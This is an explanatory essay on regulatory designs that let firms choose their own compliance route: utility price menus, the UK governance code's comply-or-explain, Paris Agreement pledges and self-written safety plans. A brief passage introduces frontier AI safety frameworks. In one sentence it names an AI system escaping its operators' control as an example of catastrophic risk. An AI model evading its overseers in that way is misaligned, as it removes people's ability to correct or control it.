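# Letting regulated parties choose their own compliance route, and what follows for frontier AI

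## Four ways to let the regulated choose, and how to tell rising standards from falling ones

Most regulation fixes one way to comply. A government sets a limit or prescribes a device, inspectors check that firms comply, and those that don't pay a penalty. But some regulators leave part of the decision to the regulated party. British energy and water companies have chosen among sets of price rules, and companies listed in London may depart from a governance code if they explain why. Countries set their own climate targets under the Paris Agreement of 2015, American meat processors write their own hygiene plans, and companies that build the most advanced AI systems write their own safety plans. Each of these parties chooses its own compliance route, meaning how it meets a requirement or is excused from it. People have long disagreed about whether such arrangements raise standards or let them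 sink toward the weakest option available.

### One hazard under four designs

Suppose a country wants every chemical plant to keep the risk of a toxic leak low, and its regulator is willing to let the plants choose how.

The regulator could write a menu, a fixed set of rules from which each plant picks one to be bound by. A plant might choose between a strict leak limit with few inspections and a looser limit with a heavy charge for every leak. The energy regulator Ofgem and the water regulator Ofwat have offered companies menus of contracts that split cost savings and overruns in different proportions. The economics consultancy Oxera explains that these menus are meant to reveal something about each company's costs, because a company that can save cheaply profits by taking the contract with the strongest incentives. Economists call this screening. Explicit menus are rare in practice, according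 to lecture slides by the economist Paul Schrimpf.

Under comply-or-explain, the regulator publishes a code instead, and a plant must either follow each provision or explain in public why it does not. If the code recommends double-walled tanks, they become the default, meaning the option a plant is expected to use unless it gives a reason not to. The best-known example is the first British code on how boards should run companies, which the Cadbury Committee published in 1992. The current version, the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), requires companies to apply its broad Principles but lets them depart from its more specific Provisions if they explain why. Provision 9, for instance, recommends that one person should not be both chair and chief executive.

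The legal duty behind the code is in the listing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial markets. The FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* requires a company to state whether it complied with all relevant Provisions throughout the year and, if it did not, to list the ones it departed from and give its reasons. A company may therefore combine the two top jobs, but it breaks the listing rules if it does not disclose this and explain why. Investors, not the regulator, are supposed to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

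In a pledge-and-review design, each plant would announce its own leak target, and everyone would meet every few years to compare the targets with the national goal. The Paris Agreement works this way. Every five years, each country submits a climate plan it sets for itself, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Technical experts and other governments review each country's progress, and all parties then assess their collective progress before the next round of NDCs. In *Paris Agreement* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which governments negotiated binding emission limits for developed countries and created a compliance body with an enforcement branch. Paris has a twelve-member committee that is meant to be facilitative and non-adversarial, and no country has a legal duty to achieve its NDC.

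The International Court of Justice read the treaty more strictly in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It found that countries have only limited discretion over what goes into an NDC, that each must put forward its highest possible ambition, and that each must make its best efforts to achieve what it pledged, though it need not guarantee success.

The last option is a self-written safety plan. The regulator lists what the plan must contain, such as an analysis of hazards, measures against them, monitoring and staff training. The firm works out the specifics for each plant and is then expected to follow the plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its usual academic name.

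Some plans bind the firms that write them more firmly than others. American meat and poultry processors must identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set their own limits at each point, and keep to those limits. They need no approval in advance, but federal inspectors may read the plan and the records and take samples. Massachusetts, by contrast, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and to have a state-authorised planner certify it. The firm need not carry out the plan, and the public never sees it.

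| Design | Who writes the options? | Who picks? | Does the pick bind? | Who reviews it? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | The regulator | Each party | Yes, until the next choice | The regulator | The penalty or charge attached to the chosen rule |
| Comply-or-explain | The code's publisher; a departing party devises its own alternative | Each party, provision by provision | No; only the duty to report and give reasons binds | Mainly investors or other readers | Nothing for an explained departure; possible sanctions for failing to report |
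| Pledge-and-review | Each party, for itself | Each party | As a duty to try, under the Paris Agreement | Experts, other parties and a periodic collective review | Publicity and assistance, rarely punishment |
| Self-written plan | Each party, within a list of required elements | Each party | It depends on the statute | The regulator or an approved third party | Anything from nothing to a penalty |

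A regulator can strengthen any of the four with a floor, a minimum that every chosen route must meet. Under the meat rules, for example, a processor that ships contaminated food is in violation, however good its plan looks. Verification is separate from a floor, and means that someone other than the regulated party checks that it did what it said. Federal inspectors verify when they sample meat, but the Massachusetts planner who certifies a firm's plan does not, because the certificate doesn't cover what the firm later does. Verification can also be partial. The British listing rules require auditors to review a company's compliance statement for only some of the Provisions.

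### Performance standards and voluntary codes

Two similar approaches are easy to confuse with these designs. One is the performance standard, which sets a goal and lets the regulated party choose how to meet it. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, which an employer may meet in whatever way is cheapest. The employer cannot propose a different limit or, instead of complying, explain that the limit does not suit its circumstances. In the four designs, regulated parties also have a choice about the requirement itself, either how strict it is or whether it applies to them at all.

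Performance standards require someone to measure the result, which Coglianese and Lazer point out is often difficult or prohibitively expensive. This helps to explain why regulators look elsewhere. Measurement is harder still for rare disasters, because a plant with no leak last year may have been safe or just lucky. Coglianese (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, urges governments to study the drawbacks of such standards as carefully as their theoretical benefits.

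Tradable pollution permits come closer to the four designs. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, note that such market-based instruments let a firm choose how much to cut pollution as well as how. But the regulator fixes total pollution in advance, and a firm that wants to pollute more has to buy permits from one that pollutes less. Comply-or-explain and pledge-and-review don't require anyone to make a stronger choice when another party makes a weak one.

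Purely voluntary self-regulation differs more fundamentally, because the firm has no duty to choose anything, though the difference can be hard to see. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its 33/50 Program, which aimed to cut releases of 17 priority chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. By the start of 1994 the agency had invited more than 8,500 of the roughly 10,000 firms concerned, and Carrigan and Harrington put participation at 13 percent of eligible firms. Each participant submitted a plan for its own reductions, but neither the plans nor the targets were binding. The EPA offered help and public recognition in return.

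33/50 was voluntary, so it falls outside the four designs, even though its collective goal and individual plans resemble pledge-and-review combined with a self-written plan. A chemical firm could ignore the EPA's invitation without breaking any rule, whereas a listed company that publishes no compliance statement breaks the listing rules, and a member of the Paris Agreement that never submits an NDC breaks the treaty.

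Countries also joined the Paris Agreement voluntarily, but joining created a duty to pledge. A code that firms may decline to sign can likewise create duties for those that do sign. The chemical industry's trade association, for example, makes its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership, so a member that ignores it could be expelled. Such a code remains voluntary for firms that stay outside. Carrigan and Harrington add that voluntary programmes tend to achieve modest improvements when firms face some threat of discipline, or public pressure, if they fall short. A regulator that could step in can therefore influence firms even where it has imposed no duty.

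### Why allow choice, and why worry about it

The usual argument for choice is that firms know their own costs and hazards better than regulators do. Coglianese and Lazer argue that measures firms design themselves may therefore cost less and work better. They also argue that managers are more likely to see their own rules as reasonable and obey them, and that flexibility lets firms experiment.

A firm won't necessarily use what it knows for the public's benefit, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. Their simple model of a self-written plan shows why. Let *M* be the firm's payoff from carrying out its plan, which is negative if the safety measures cost more than they save, and let *P* be the penalty it expects for not carrying it out. A firm that cares only about money carries out the plan it has written if *M* is greater than −*P*, that is, if the net cost of acting is less than the expected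 penalty.

Some firms will plan without any rule. If a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a $1 million saving, and otherwise expects to find nothing worth doing, planning is worth $100,000 to it, and it will plan voluntarily if the exercise costs less than that. But where *P* is zero, as it is for an unexecuted plan in Massachusetts, the model predicts that the firm will carry out only the measures that pay for themselves. Neighbours and workers, who would receive the rest of the safety benefit, won't get it. Carrigan and Harrington describe the same worry from the inspector's side, that firms can exploit the regulator's ignorance by doing the minimum, or treat the planning as a formality.

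### Ratchet or drift

In a ratchet, standards rise over time and do not fall back. In drift, parties move toward the least demanding option open to them. (In the economics of utilities, Schrimpf's slides use "ratchet" differently, for a regulator's habit of resetting a firm's cost benchmark as the regulator learns more.) Supporters of flexible designs tend to predict a ratchet and critics tend to predict drift, and both can usually find a statistic that seems to support them. A fair test has three parts.

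1. Track the weakest party, the median and the strongest separately.
2. Separate what parties write from what they do.
3. Compare both with the size of the risk, which may itself be growing.

An average can hide the party that matters most. Say four plants each have a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster each year and a fifth has a 5 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in a year is about 5.4 percent. If the four safer plants halve their risk, the median risk also halves, but the probability of at least one disaster falls only to 5.2 percent. If the fifth plant alone halves its risk, that probability falls to 2.9 percent. The median still shows ordinary practice, and the strongest party shows what is feasible and whether the leaders are maintaining their standards. When the leaders improve and the laggards get worse, neither "ratchet" nor "drift"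 describes the whole group.

Documents can make conduct look better or worse than it is, though the more common fear is that they make it look better. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) mentions past concerns that some British companies were reporting full compliance with the governance code when they had departed from it. Anyone who counted only the statements would have recorded those companies as fully compliant.

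Total risk can grow even as standards rise. If every plant halves its chance of a leak per tonne of chemicals while the industry triples its output, each plant is better run, but the country should expect 50% more leaks. That counts as a ratchet if the term refers to standards of practice, but not if it refers to how well people are protected, which is what those living near the plants will care about.

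By the EPA's own assessment, releases of the chemicals listed in the 33/50 Program fell by the intended 50 percent. A fall in actual releases is better evidence than pledges, but the total does not show how the worst polluters behaved, and most eligible firms never joined. Carrigan and Harrington also warn that, in studies of voluntary programmes generally, the firms that join may be those that would have improved anyway, and other regulations may take effect at the same time.

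### Why a rising compliance rate proves little

Regulators usually measure compliance by the share of parties that comply. This share compares conduct with a rule, so it can be high because the rule is easy, and it can rise because conduct improved or because someone relaxed the rule. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but argued that this is often because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The problem is worse where each party sets its own target, since the easiest way for a party to comply fully is to promise very little.

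The British governance code illustrates several of these difficulties. Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2025* (2025) found that 69 percent of companies claimed full compliance, up from 65 percent a year earlier, which may indicate a modest rise in standards. But according to the online summary, Grant Thornton's *Governance is growing but is it growing in the right places* (2025), the share of non-complying companies that gave more than a bare explanation remained at 29 percent. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) had also found fewer departures from the code than before, and attributed this mainly to the end of old executive pension contracts that had not met it. That change is real, but it is little evidence that boards in general were becoming more careful.

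The code's publisher doesn't treat full compliance as the goal either. When the FRC (2025) examined 100 companies and found that 25 had disclosed a departure, its director of regulatory standards called clear explanations "just as valid as compliance". On that view, a company that departs for good reasons has done as well as one that complies, but the compliance rate doesn't measure whether the reasons were good.

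A falling compliance rate doesn't prove that standards are falling either. The 2024 code added a demanding requirement on internal controls, Provision 29, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. Grant Thornton found that only 45 percent of companies met it at least partly in 2025. If every board had then carried on as before, recorded compliance would have dropped because the code had become stricter.

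### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or comparable, largely irreversible harm. For AI, the usual examples are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and a system that escapes its operators' control. Statutes set their own thresholds for the term.

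A safety framework is a plan that an AI company writes for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. The first frameworks appeared before any statute required them, so a company that wrote nothing broke no rule. They therefore began as voluntary codes under the test that separates 33/50 from the Paris Agreement.

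## Menus of rules, and when a firm's choice reveals its costs

Building a second water main beside the first would be wasteful, so the owner of the first has no competitor and a regulator limits what it may charge. The regulator wants customers to pay what it costs to run the network well and no more. But the company knows its pipes and how hard its managers are trying, while the regulator sees only what the company spends.

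In 1986 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out that a regulator in this position should offer a menu of contracts and let the company pick. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, sets out their model.

### A fixed price or reimbursed costs

Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives an agreed sum whatever it spends. It keeps every pound it saves, so it tries hard to cut costs, but a company with naturally low costs may collect far more than it needs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the regulator pays whatever the company spends, so the company makes no excess profit but has no reason to save.

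Suppose a company's baseline cost is either 90 or 110, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. Its managers can cut the cost by 10 if they work harder, but the extra effort is as bad for them as losing 4. A regulator that offers a single fixed price has to set it at 104 to keep the high-cost company in business, because that company will spend 100 and its managers will need another 4 to make up for the effort. The low-cost company would have accepted 84, so it keeps the other 20. If the regulator reimburses costs instead, the managers don't make the effort, and the regulator pays 90 or 110, an average of 100.

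Now let the company choose between a fixed price of 85 and reimbursement. Its profit, after counting the burden of effort, is as follows.

| Company | Fixed price of 85 | Costs reimbursed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost (baseline 90) | 85 − 80 − 4 = 1 | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| High-cost (baseline 110) | 85 − 100 − 4 = −19 | 110 − 110 = 0 |

The low-cost company takes the fixed price and the high-cost company takes reimbursement. The regulator pays 85 or 110, an average of 97.5, which is less than it would pay if it offered either contract alone. It also learns which kind of company it is dealing with. A regulator that knew this from the start would pay 84 or 104, an average of 94, which is 3.5 less.

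The menu has to satisfy two sets of conditions. Write *U*(L,F) for the low-cost company's profit under the fixed price, *U*(H,R) for the high-cost company's profit under reimbursement, and so on. The participation conditions require that neither company would do better by leaving the industry:

*U*(L,F) ≥ 0 and *U*(H,R) ≥ 0.

The incentive-compatibility conditions require that neither would do better with the contract meant for the other:

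*U*(L,F) ≥ *U*(L,R) and *U*(H,R) ≥ *U*(H,F).

Here the participation conditions are 1 ≥ 0 and 0 ≥ 0, and the incentive-compatibility conditions are 1 ≥ 0 and 0 ≥ −19. The model adds a condition for effort because the regulator can't see effort, so the contract itself must make it worthwhile. Only the fixed price does so.

A menu can sort companies by cost without saving the regulator money. Any fixed price between 84 and 104 would separate these two, but at 95 the regulator would pay 102.5 on average, more than if it had reimbursed everyone. Savings also depend on the mix of companies. If only one in ten had low costs, the menu with the price of 85 would cost 107.5 on average, and the regulator would pay less by offering everyone a fixed price of 104.

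In Laffont and Tirole's full model, costs can lie anywhere in a range and the menu has a contract for every point in it. The company announces an expected cost *ĉ*, and after its actual cost *c* comes in, the regulator pays

*T* = *a*(*ĉ*) + *b*(*ĉ*) × (*c* − *ĉ*),

where *a* is a lump sum and *b* is the share of any overrun that the regulator bears. For the company with the lowest costs *b* is zero, which makes its contract a fixed price. For all others *b* is positive, so they make less effort than would be efficient. The regulator accepts this waste on purpose, because a fixed price generous enough to keep high-cost companies in business would also be open to low-cost ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws the moral that unnecessarily high costs aren't necessarily a sign of bad regulation.

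### How far two options will go

A regulator is unlikely to write a full menu, with a contract for every possible cost. William Rogerson showed in 2003 that a menu with two options, a fixed price and cost reimbursement, can capture at least three quarters of the full menu's gain, provided every cost in the range is equally likely. Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, confirmed this but found that the share can drop below 20 percent when the range is wide and high costs are likely. In that case, replacing the fixed price with a contract that shares costs in a constant proportion captures more than 80 percent of the gain.

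Economists disagree about how much offering firms a choice of contracts is worth in practice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites an estimate that France could have raised welfare significantly by offering its public transport operators the two simple contracts. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, adds that the same two contracts minimise the most a buyer can expect to pay when it doesn't know how its supplier feels about cutting costs. But Brown and Sappington (2018), in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies*, found that the gains from offering a choice are typically minimal for small local energy projects run by electricity distributors.

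A further difficulty is that regulators reset price controls every few years. If the regulator in the example uses what it learned in the first round, it will offer 84 to the company that took the fixed price. It will offer a fixed price of 104 to the company that chose reimbursement, which is cheaper than paying 110 again. A low-cost company that expects this will choose reimbursement in the first round, giving up a profit of 1 to earn 20 in the second. To prevent this, the regulator would have to commit to offering the original menu both times, ignoring what it had learned, and few regulators can make that commitment credibly.

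### British energy and water menus

Ofgem offered its first menu to electricity distributors in 2004, and later extended menus to all the energy networks it regulates, under the name Information Quality Incentive (IQI). Ofwat adopted a menu for the 2010–15 price controls. Both regulators first applied their menus only to capital spending, and later to total spending.

Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2008) reproduces the menu that Ofwat was then proposing. The regulator sets a baseline, its own estimate of what the company needs, and calls it 100. The company submits a spending plan, and the lower the plan, the larger the share of any saving or overspend it keeps: 35 percent for a plan of 90, 30 percent for 100 and 25 percent for 110. Ofwat would also add a small sum for a low plan and subtract one for a high plan. The total reward is

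(allowed spending − actual spending) × the company's share + the added sum,

which gives these results, as percentages of the baseline.

| Actual spending | Plan of 90 | Plan of 100 | Plan of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | **3.25** | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 100 | −0.25 | **0.00** | −0.25 |
| 110 | −3.75 | −3.00 | **−2.75** |

In each row the company does best if its plan matches what it will spend, and in each column it does better by spending less. So the menu rewards both an honest forecast and low spending, though the reward for honesty is small. A company that will spend 90 loses only 0.25 by forecasting 100.

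A company can gain much more by moving the baseline. If it spends £100 million against a baseline of £100 million, it earns no reward. If it persuades the regulator to set the baseline at £111 million, the same spending is about 90 percent of the baseline, and it earns about £3.6 million. Oxera saw a version of this problem in Ofwat's proposal to set part of the baseline from companies' own first plans, because companies would have a reason to inflate those plans.

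The baseline was also Ofgem's main reason for dropping the IQI. Ofgem's *Business plans and totex incentive workshop* (2018) reported that companies' forecasts had been systematically higher than their latest expected spending, though it allowed that part of the gap could be real efficiency. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) dropped the scheme for gas networks and electricity transmission. It said that the IQI could work only if Ofgem's view of costs was independent of the companies', and that in these sectors it wasn't. Ofgem also called the scheme complex and often misunderstood. Among the companies whose plans Ofgem had not approved early in the previous round, only one had submitted a plan within 4 percent of what Ofgem considered efficient.

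Utility Week (2019) reported that Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, welcomed the removal of the IQI, as did an energy policy group at the University of Exeter that had accused electricity distributors of gaming the scheme. SP Energy Networks, which would be subject to the replacement, admitted that the IQI had flaws but wanted Ofgem to improve it.

Under the replacement, companies no longer choose their share of savings. Ofgem planned to set the share at 50 percent for costs it could estimate with confidence and 15 percent for the rest, then blend the two into one rate for each company. A company with equal amounts of each would keep 32.5 percent of its savings. Ofgem also planned to fine companies 10 percent of any poorly justified costs it removed from their plans. Ofgem still wants honest forecasts, and its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) covers the successors of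 both measures in a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives".

Ofwat's experience is harder to interpret. After its 2014 price review, companies could move from the menu position their plans implied. In Ofwat's list, final choices for water supply range from 91.5 for South West to 125.0 for Bristol, so companies didn't all pick the same contract. Six of the 18 companies changed position in water or wastewater, and every change was downward. Northumbrian, for instance, went from 98.3 to 94.0 in water. The companies that moved may have padded their plans, or they may have found new savings in the meantime.

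In the next review, a company's share of savings still depended on how much it had asked for, and some people now worried that companies had asked for too little to get a better rate. Ofwat's *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) said in response that there was no evidence of companies going below an efficient level.

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody outside a company can observe what it truly expected to spend, which is what a menu is meant to reveal. But the British record shows that a menu cannot replace a regulator's own knowledge, because someone still has to audit the accounts and estimate a baseline. *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* makes the same point about incentive schemes in general.

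### The Swiss choice between a tax and a commitment

Switzerland has used a menu of rules for carbon emissions. A firm could pay the carbon tax, or it could commit to a prescribed cut in emissions and in return get the tax refunded and receive tradable permits for its remaining emissions. Krysiak and Oberauner (2008) based a model on this scheme in *Environmental Policy à la Carte* to find out whether firms would choose the option best for society.

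A tax fixes the price of a tonne of emissions and lets the quantity vary, while a permit market does the reverse. In the model, cutting emissions by an amount *a* costs a firm

*C*(*a*) = (*α* + *θ*)*a* + *a*²/2*β*,

where *θ* stands for unpredictable changes such as fuel prices, and a higher *β* means that the cost of each extra cut rises more slowly. Only the firm knows its *β*. Under the tax, a firm cuts more when cutting is cheap and less when it is expensive. This saves the firm money but makes total emissions swing from year to year, and the swings do harm because damage rises faster than emissions. Firms with a high *β* swing the most, so they belong in the permit market, and firms with a low *β* should pay the tax.

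Firms wouldn't divide this way without a correction by the regulator. A taxed firm pays for every tonne, whereas a firm in the permit market gets most or all of its permits free, and that subsidy attracts firms of every kind. Krysiak and Oberauner show that the regulator can correct this by exempting part of each taxed firm's emissions or by auctioning some of the permits. In one version of their numerical example, a firm in the permit market receives 1.320 units of free permits and a taxed firm needs an exemption of 1.072 units. Slightly more than half of the firms then choose the tax, and the expected cost to society is about 20 percent lower than under a tax alone or permits alone.

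The 20 percent figure is a poor guide to what Switzerland might have saved. Firms in the example emit 1.3 units on average, more than the 1.0 they would emit with no abatement, so the example can only illustrate the mechanism. The qualitative finding is more useful. When Krysiak and Oberauner wrote, the Swiss scheme had neither an exemption nor an auction, and they concluded that too many firms had very likely chosen permits.

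Timing also matters in the model, because firms must commit before they know what the coming years' cuts will cost. If they could wait, their choices would partly reflect fuel prices and reveal less about their technology.

### A general duty or a detailed standard

Some safety laws instead let a firm choose between meeting a general duty, such as keeping risk below a certain level by whatever means it likes, and following a detailed standard that prescribes particular precautions. The EU gives AI developers a similar choice between following a code of practice and complying by other means.

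*Choosing Whether to Comply with a General Duty* (Calcott, 2017) models the decision. Let *x* be a precaution that the standard covers, such as the thickness of a tank wall, and *y* a precaution it leaves out, such as staff training. The probability of an accident, *π*(*x*,*y*), falls as either increases. A firm meets the standard if *x* is at least *x̄*, and it meets the duty if *π* is no higher than a ceiling *π̃*.

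Calcott proves that if a firm prefers the standard, it would have been safer under the duty. The duty lets a firm choose the cheapest mix of precautions that achieves the required safety. If the standard made the firm at least that safe, the firm could do better by meeting the duty with its own mix, so it would not prefer the standard.

The standard can still reduce risk. Calcott also proves that raising *x̄* makes firms that follow the standard safer, even though they may respond by spending less on *y*. And some firms would not comply at all if the duty were the only lawful route. The standard may be cheap enough for them to follow, and following it reduces their risk.

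Whether the choice makes the public safer therefore depends on how many firms were complying before. Suppose a country has 100 plants, and the annual chance of an accident is 1 percent at a plant that meets the duty, 2 percent at one that follows the standard and 5 percent at one that ignores both. If 80 plants meet the duty and 20 ignore both, the expected number of accidents is 1.8 a year. If the regulator then allows the standard as an alternative and every plant switches to it, the number rises to 2.0. If 40 plants had been ignoring both instead of 20, the same switch would reduce it from 2.6 to 2.0. With these figures, allowing the choice prevents accidents only if more than a quarter of the plants had been ignoring the duty.

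### When nobody prices the harm

A well-designed utility menu still leaves out whatever the regulator cannot measure. If the low-cost company on the fixed price of 85 saves another 3 by skipping maintenance, and nobody will notice for years, it keeps the 3. Under reimbursement it would gain nothing by skipping the work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that where customers can't judge quality before they buy, a regulator who cares about quality should offer weaker incentives to cut costs.

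The problem is worse when the harm falls on people who are neither customers nor parties to the contract. For example, a regulator might let chemical plants choose between a strict rule and a loose one.

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a low-cost plant | 6 | 1 |
| Cost to a high-cost plant | 12 | 2 |
| Expected harm to neighbours | 2 | 10 |

Counting everyone's costs, the low-cost plant should follow the strict rule, for a total of 8 instead of 11, and the high-cost plant should follow the loose rule, for a total of 12 instead of 14. But if the plants pay nothing for the harm, both choose the loose rule, which costs the low-cost plant 1 instead of 6 and the high-cost plant 2 instead of 12. Because they choose the same rule, the regulator learns nothing about either plant's costs. With equal numbers of each kind, the average total cost is 11.5, compared with 11 if everyone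 had to follow the strict rule.

If the regulator charges each plant for the expected harm, the low-cost plant pays 8 under the strict rule and 11 under the loose one, while the high-cost plant pays 14 and 12. The low-cost plant therefore chooses the strict rule and the high-cost plant the loose one, which is best for society and lowers the average total cost to 10. The charge need not equal the harm exactly, because any surcharge on the loose rule between 5 and 10 would lead to the same choices. Below 5, both plants still choose the loose rule. A regulator that cannot charge at least 5 would do better to remove the loose rule from the menu.

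Penalties can serve as prices too. *Punishment Menus* (Alfago, Klick and Mungan, 2026) proposes letting people choose in advance between frequent audits with low penalties and rare audits with high ones. In the model, people who seldom break the rules choose the high penalties because they expect to pay them rarely, and people who often break the rules choose the frequent audits. The regulator then spends less on auditing and deters more violations than it could with a single scheme. But a penalty works as a price only if the auditor can detect the violation and the violator can pay, so the price would still be too low for a firm that could cause more harm than it could pay for.

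## Comply-or-explain codes for listed companies

Letting companies choose among rules works only if someone penalizes them for choosing the weaker options. Comply-or-explain sets no penalty for departing from the code. A company with a poor excuse pays the regulator nothing, and suffers only if its shareholders sell their shares or vote against its directors.

### The Cadbury Code

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury to examine how boards account to shareholders. Confidence in company accounts was low, and scandals at the bank BCCI and at Robert Maxwell's companies added to the concern. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), better known as the Cadbury Committee, wrote a Code of Best Practice for every listed company registered in the UK.

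The committee based the code closely on what well-run companies already did. The Stock Exchange then made comply-or-explain a condition of listing, so a company that stayed silent risked public censure, as it would for breaking any other listing rule.

Shareholders were to judge a company's reasons for departing from the code because they own the company and appoint its directors. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009), in *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'*, point out that this also keeps the system simple, because the code's writers don't have to foresee which companies a provision won't suit and no separate body is needed to rule on exceptions.

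The committee preferred a voluntary code to a statute because it thought a statute would set only a minimum standard and encourage boards to follow the letter of the rules rather than the spirit. The lawyer Vanessa Knapp argues in the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a book of essays for the code's twentieth anniversary, that penalties for falling short would have created much more pressure to set standards most companies could meet at once. But the committee warned that legislation would probably follow if companies failed to support the code.

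### Comply or explain, and apply and explain

The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) calls the duty attached to the current code's broad Principles "apply and explain" rather than "comply or explain". A company may not depart from any Principle and must report how it applied each one. Under the Principle on shareholder engagement, for example, a board may choose how to engage with shareholders but may not decline to do so. The Wates Principles, a code for large private companies, also use apply and explain, according to Mondaq's *Corporate governance FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies*.

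A Dutch code of 2003 and a South African code of 2009 used the phrase "apply or explain", a gentler name for the same choice that comply-or-explain gives companies. The finance professor Marco Becht writes in the FRC essays that the phrase was meant to let companies depart from a code without shame, and that its effectiveness is debatable.

The Principles are so general that almost any company can say it applies them. Most research therefore looks at detailed provisions, where a reader can tell whether a company has departed from them and what reason it gave.

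### A specific explanation and an empty one

The board supervises the chief executive, and the chair leads the board. The provision against one person holding both jobs is meant to stop chief executives from leading their own supervision.

In 2001 one person was both chairman and chief executive of Wilson Bowden, a housebuilder. The company told shareholders that this "does not work to the disadvantage of the Company or its shareholders". Any company could give that explanation, and it contains no facts that an investor could check.

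A specific explanation might say that the chief executive resigned in March and that the chair is filling in while the board looks for a successor. It might add that a director independent of management leads the board whenever it discusses the chair's work, and that the new chief executive will start by January. An investor could check each of these statements and complain in January if nothing had changed.

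The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) says a good explanation should set out the background, give a convincing rationale, consider the risks and how the company is reducing them, state when the company intends to comply, and be understandable and persuasive. In a random sample of 100 companies, the FRC identified 74 departures but only four high-quality explanations. Sixteen companies had departed from Provision 9, which requires the chair to be independent on appointment and bars one person from being both chair and chief executive. None of the sixteen gave a satisfactory reason.

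A permanent departure is harder to justify than a temporary one. The FRC praised one company's explanation for keeping an executive chair, which described the person's experience, the limits on the role and the checks on it. But the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) criticised companies that cited only a chair's experience or knowledge to justify keeping them beyond the recommended nine years. Any board member should have those, so the company has to explain why it needs this particular person.

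### What British companies did between 1998 and 2004

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, used the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies to track compliance with eight provisions of the Combined Code, which succeeded the Cadbury Code in 1998. Each of their 10,288 observations covered one company and one provision in one year. Companies complied in 84.7 percent of them, and compliance rose every year.

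| | Start (1998–99) | End (2003–04) |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance with a provision | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| Directors' contracts of one year or less | 35% | 80% |
| A senior independent director on the board | 57% | 92% |
| Companies departing from at least one provision | More than 90% | 44% |

Companies changed their practices most where the new code differed most from the Cadbury Code. These areas were directors' contracts, which the Cadbury Code had limited to three years, and the senior independent director, a role it had not covered, to whom shareholders can take concerns about the chair. Compliance with the audit committee provision, which had changed less, stayed about the same.

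The explanations were much worse than the compliance rates. Companies gave no reason for 17 percent of their 1,576 departures from provisions, although the code required one. Arcot and colleagues counted a reason as specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company's circumstances, whether or not it made business sense. Even by that generous standard, out of every ten departures from a typical provision, about two came with a specific reason, six with a general one and two with none.

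The share of explanations that gave specific reasons rose after 2001 because companies with poor explanations switched to full compliance sooner than the others. Most companies kept the same explanation year after year until they switched. Suppose 20 companies depart from a provision, 5 with specific reasons and 15 with poor ones. If 10 of the poor explainers start to comply and no explanation changes, the share with specific reasons rises from 25 to 50 percent.

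Companies also rarely stopped complying once they had started. If they were adjusting their boards to changing circumstances, some should have stopped and given good reasons. Arcot and colleagues found only one company that did so for a reason that wasn't purely temporary.

Shareholders seemed not to mind. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions, had no non-executive directors, and gave poor explanations or none. Its shareholders apparently didn't object while the business was doing well. In 2004 Morrison took over its rival Safeway, and that July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, quickly followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. By July 2005 its shares had underperformed the FTSE 100 by nearly 40 percent.

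These companies may make the whole market look better than it was. They all belonged to the FTSE 350 index of large companies at the end of 2003, so any that had collapsed or shrunk before then are missing. The study also left out banks and insurers, which follow additional rules.

### Explanations in Britain and Germany

Seidl and colleagues analysed the compliance statements published in 2006 by the 130 largest companies on each of the London and Frankfurt stock exchanges, excluding three companies that had published none. The other 257 companies reported 708 departures from the national codes, which had 48 provisions in Britain and 82 in Germany.

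Some companies disclosed only that they had departed from a provision of the code. Others described what they did instead but didn't say why. Many of the reasons companies gave concerned their size, structure or industry, as the Cadbury Committee had intended. But some companies objected to the provision itself, or argued that a code was the wrong way to regulate the matter.

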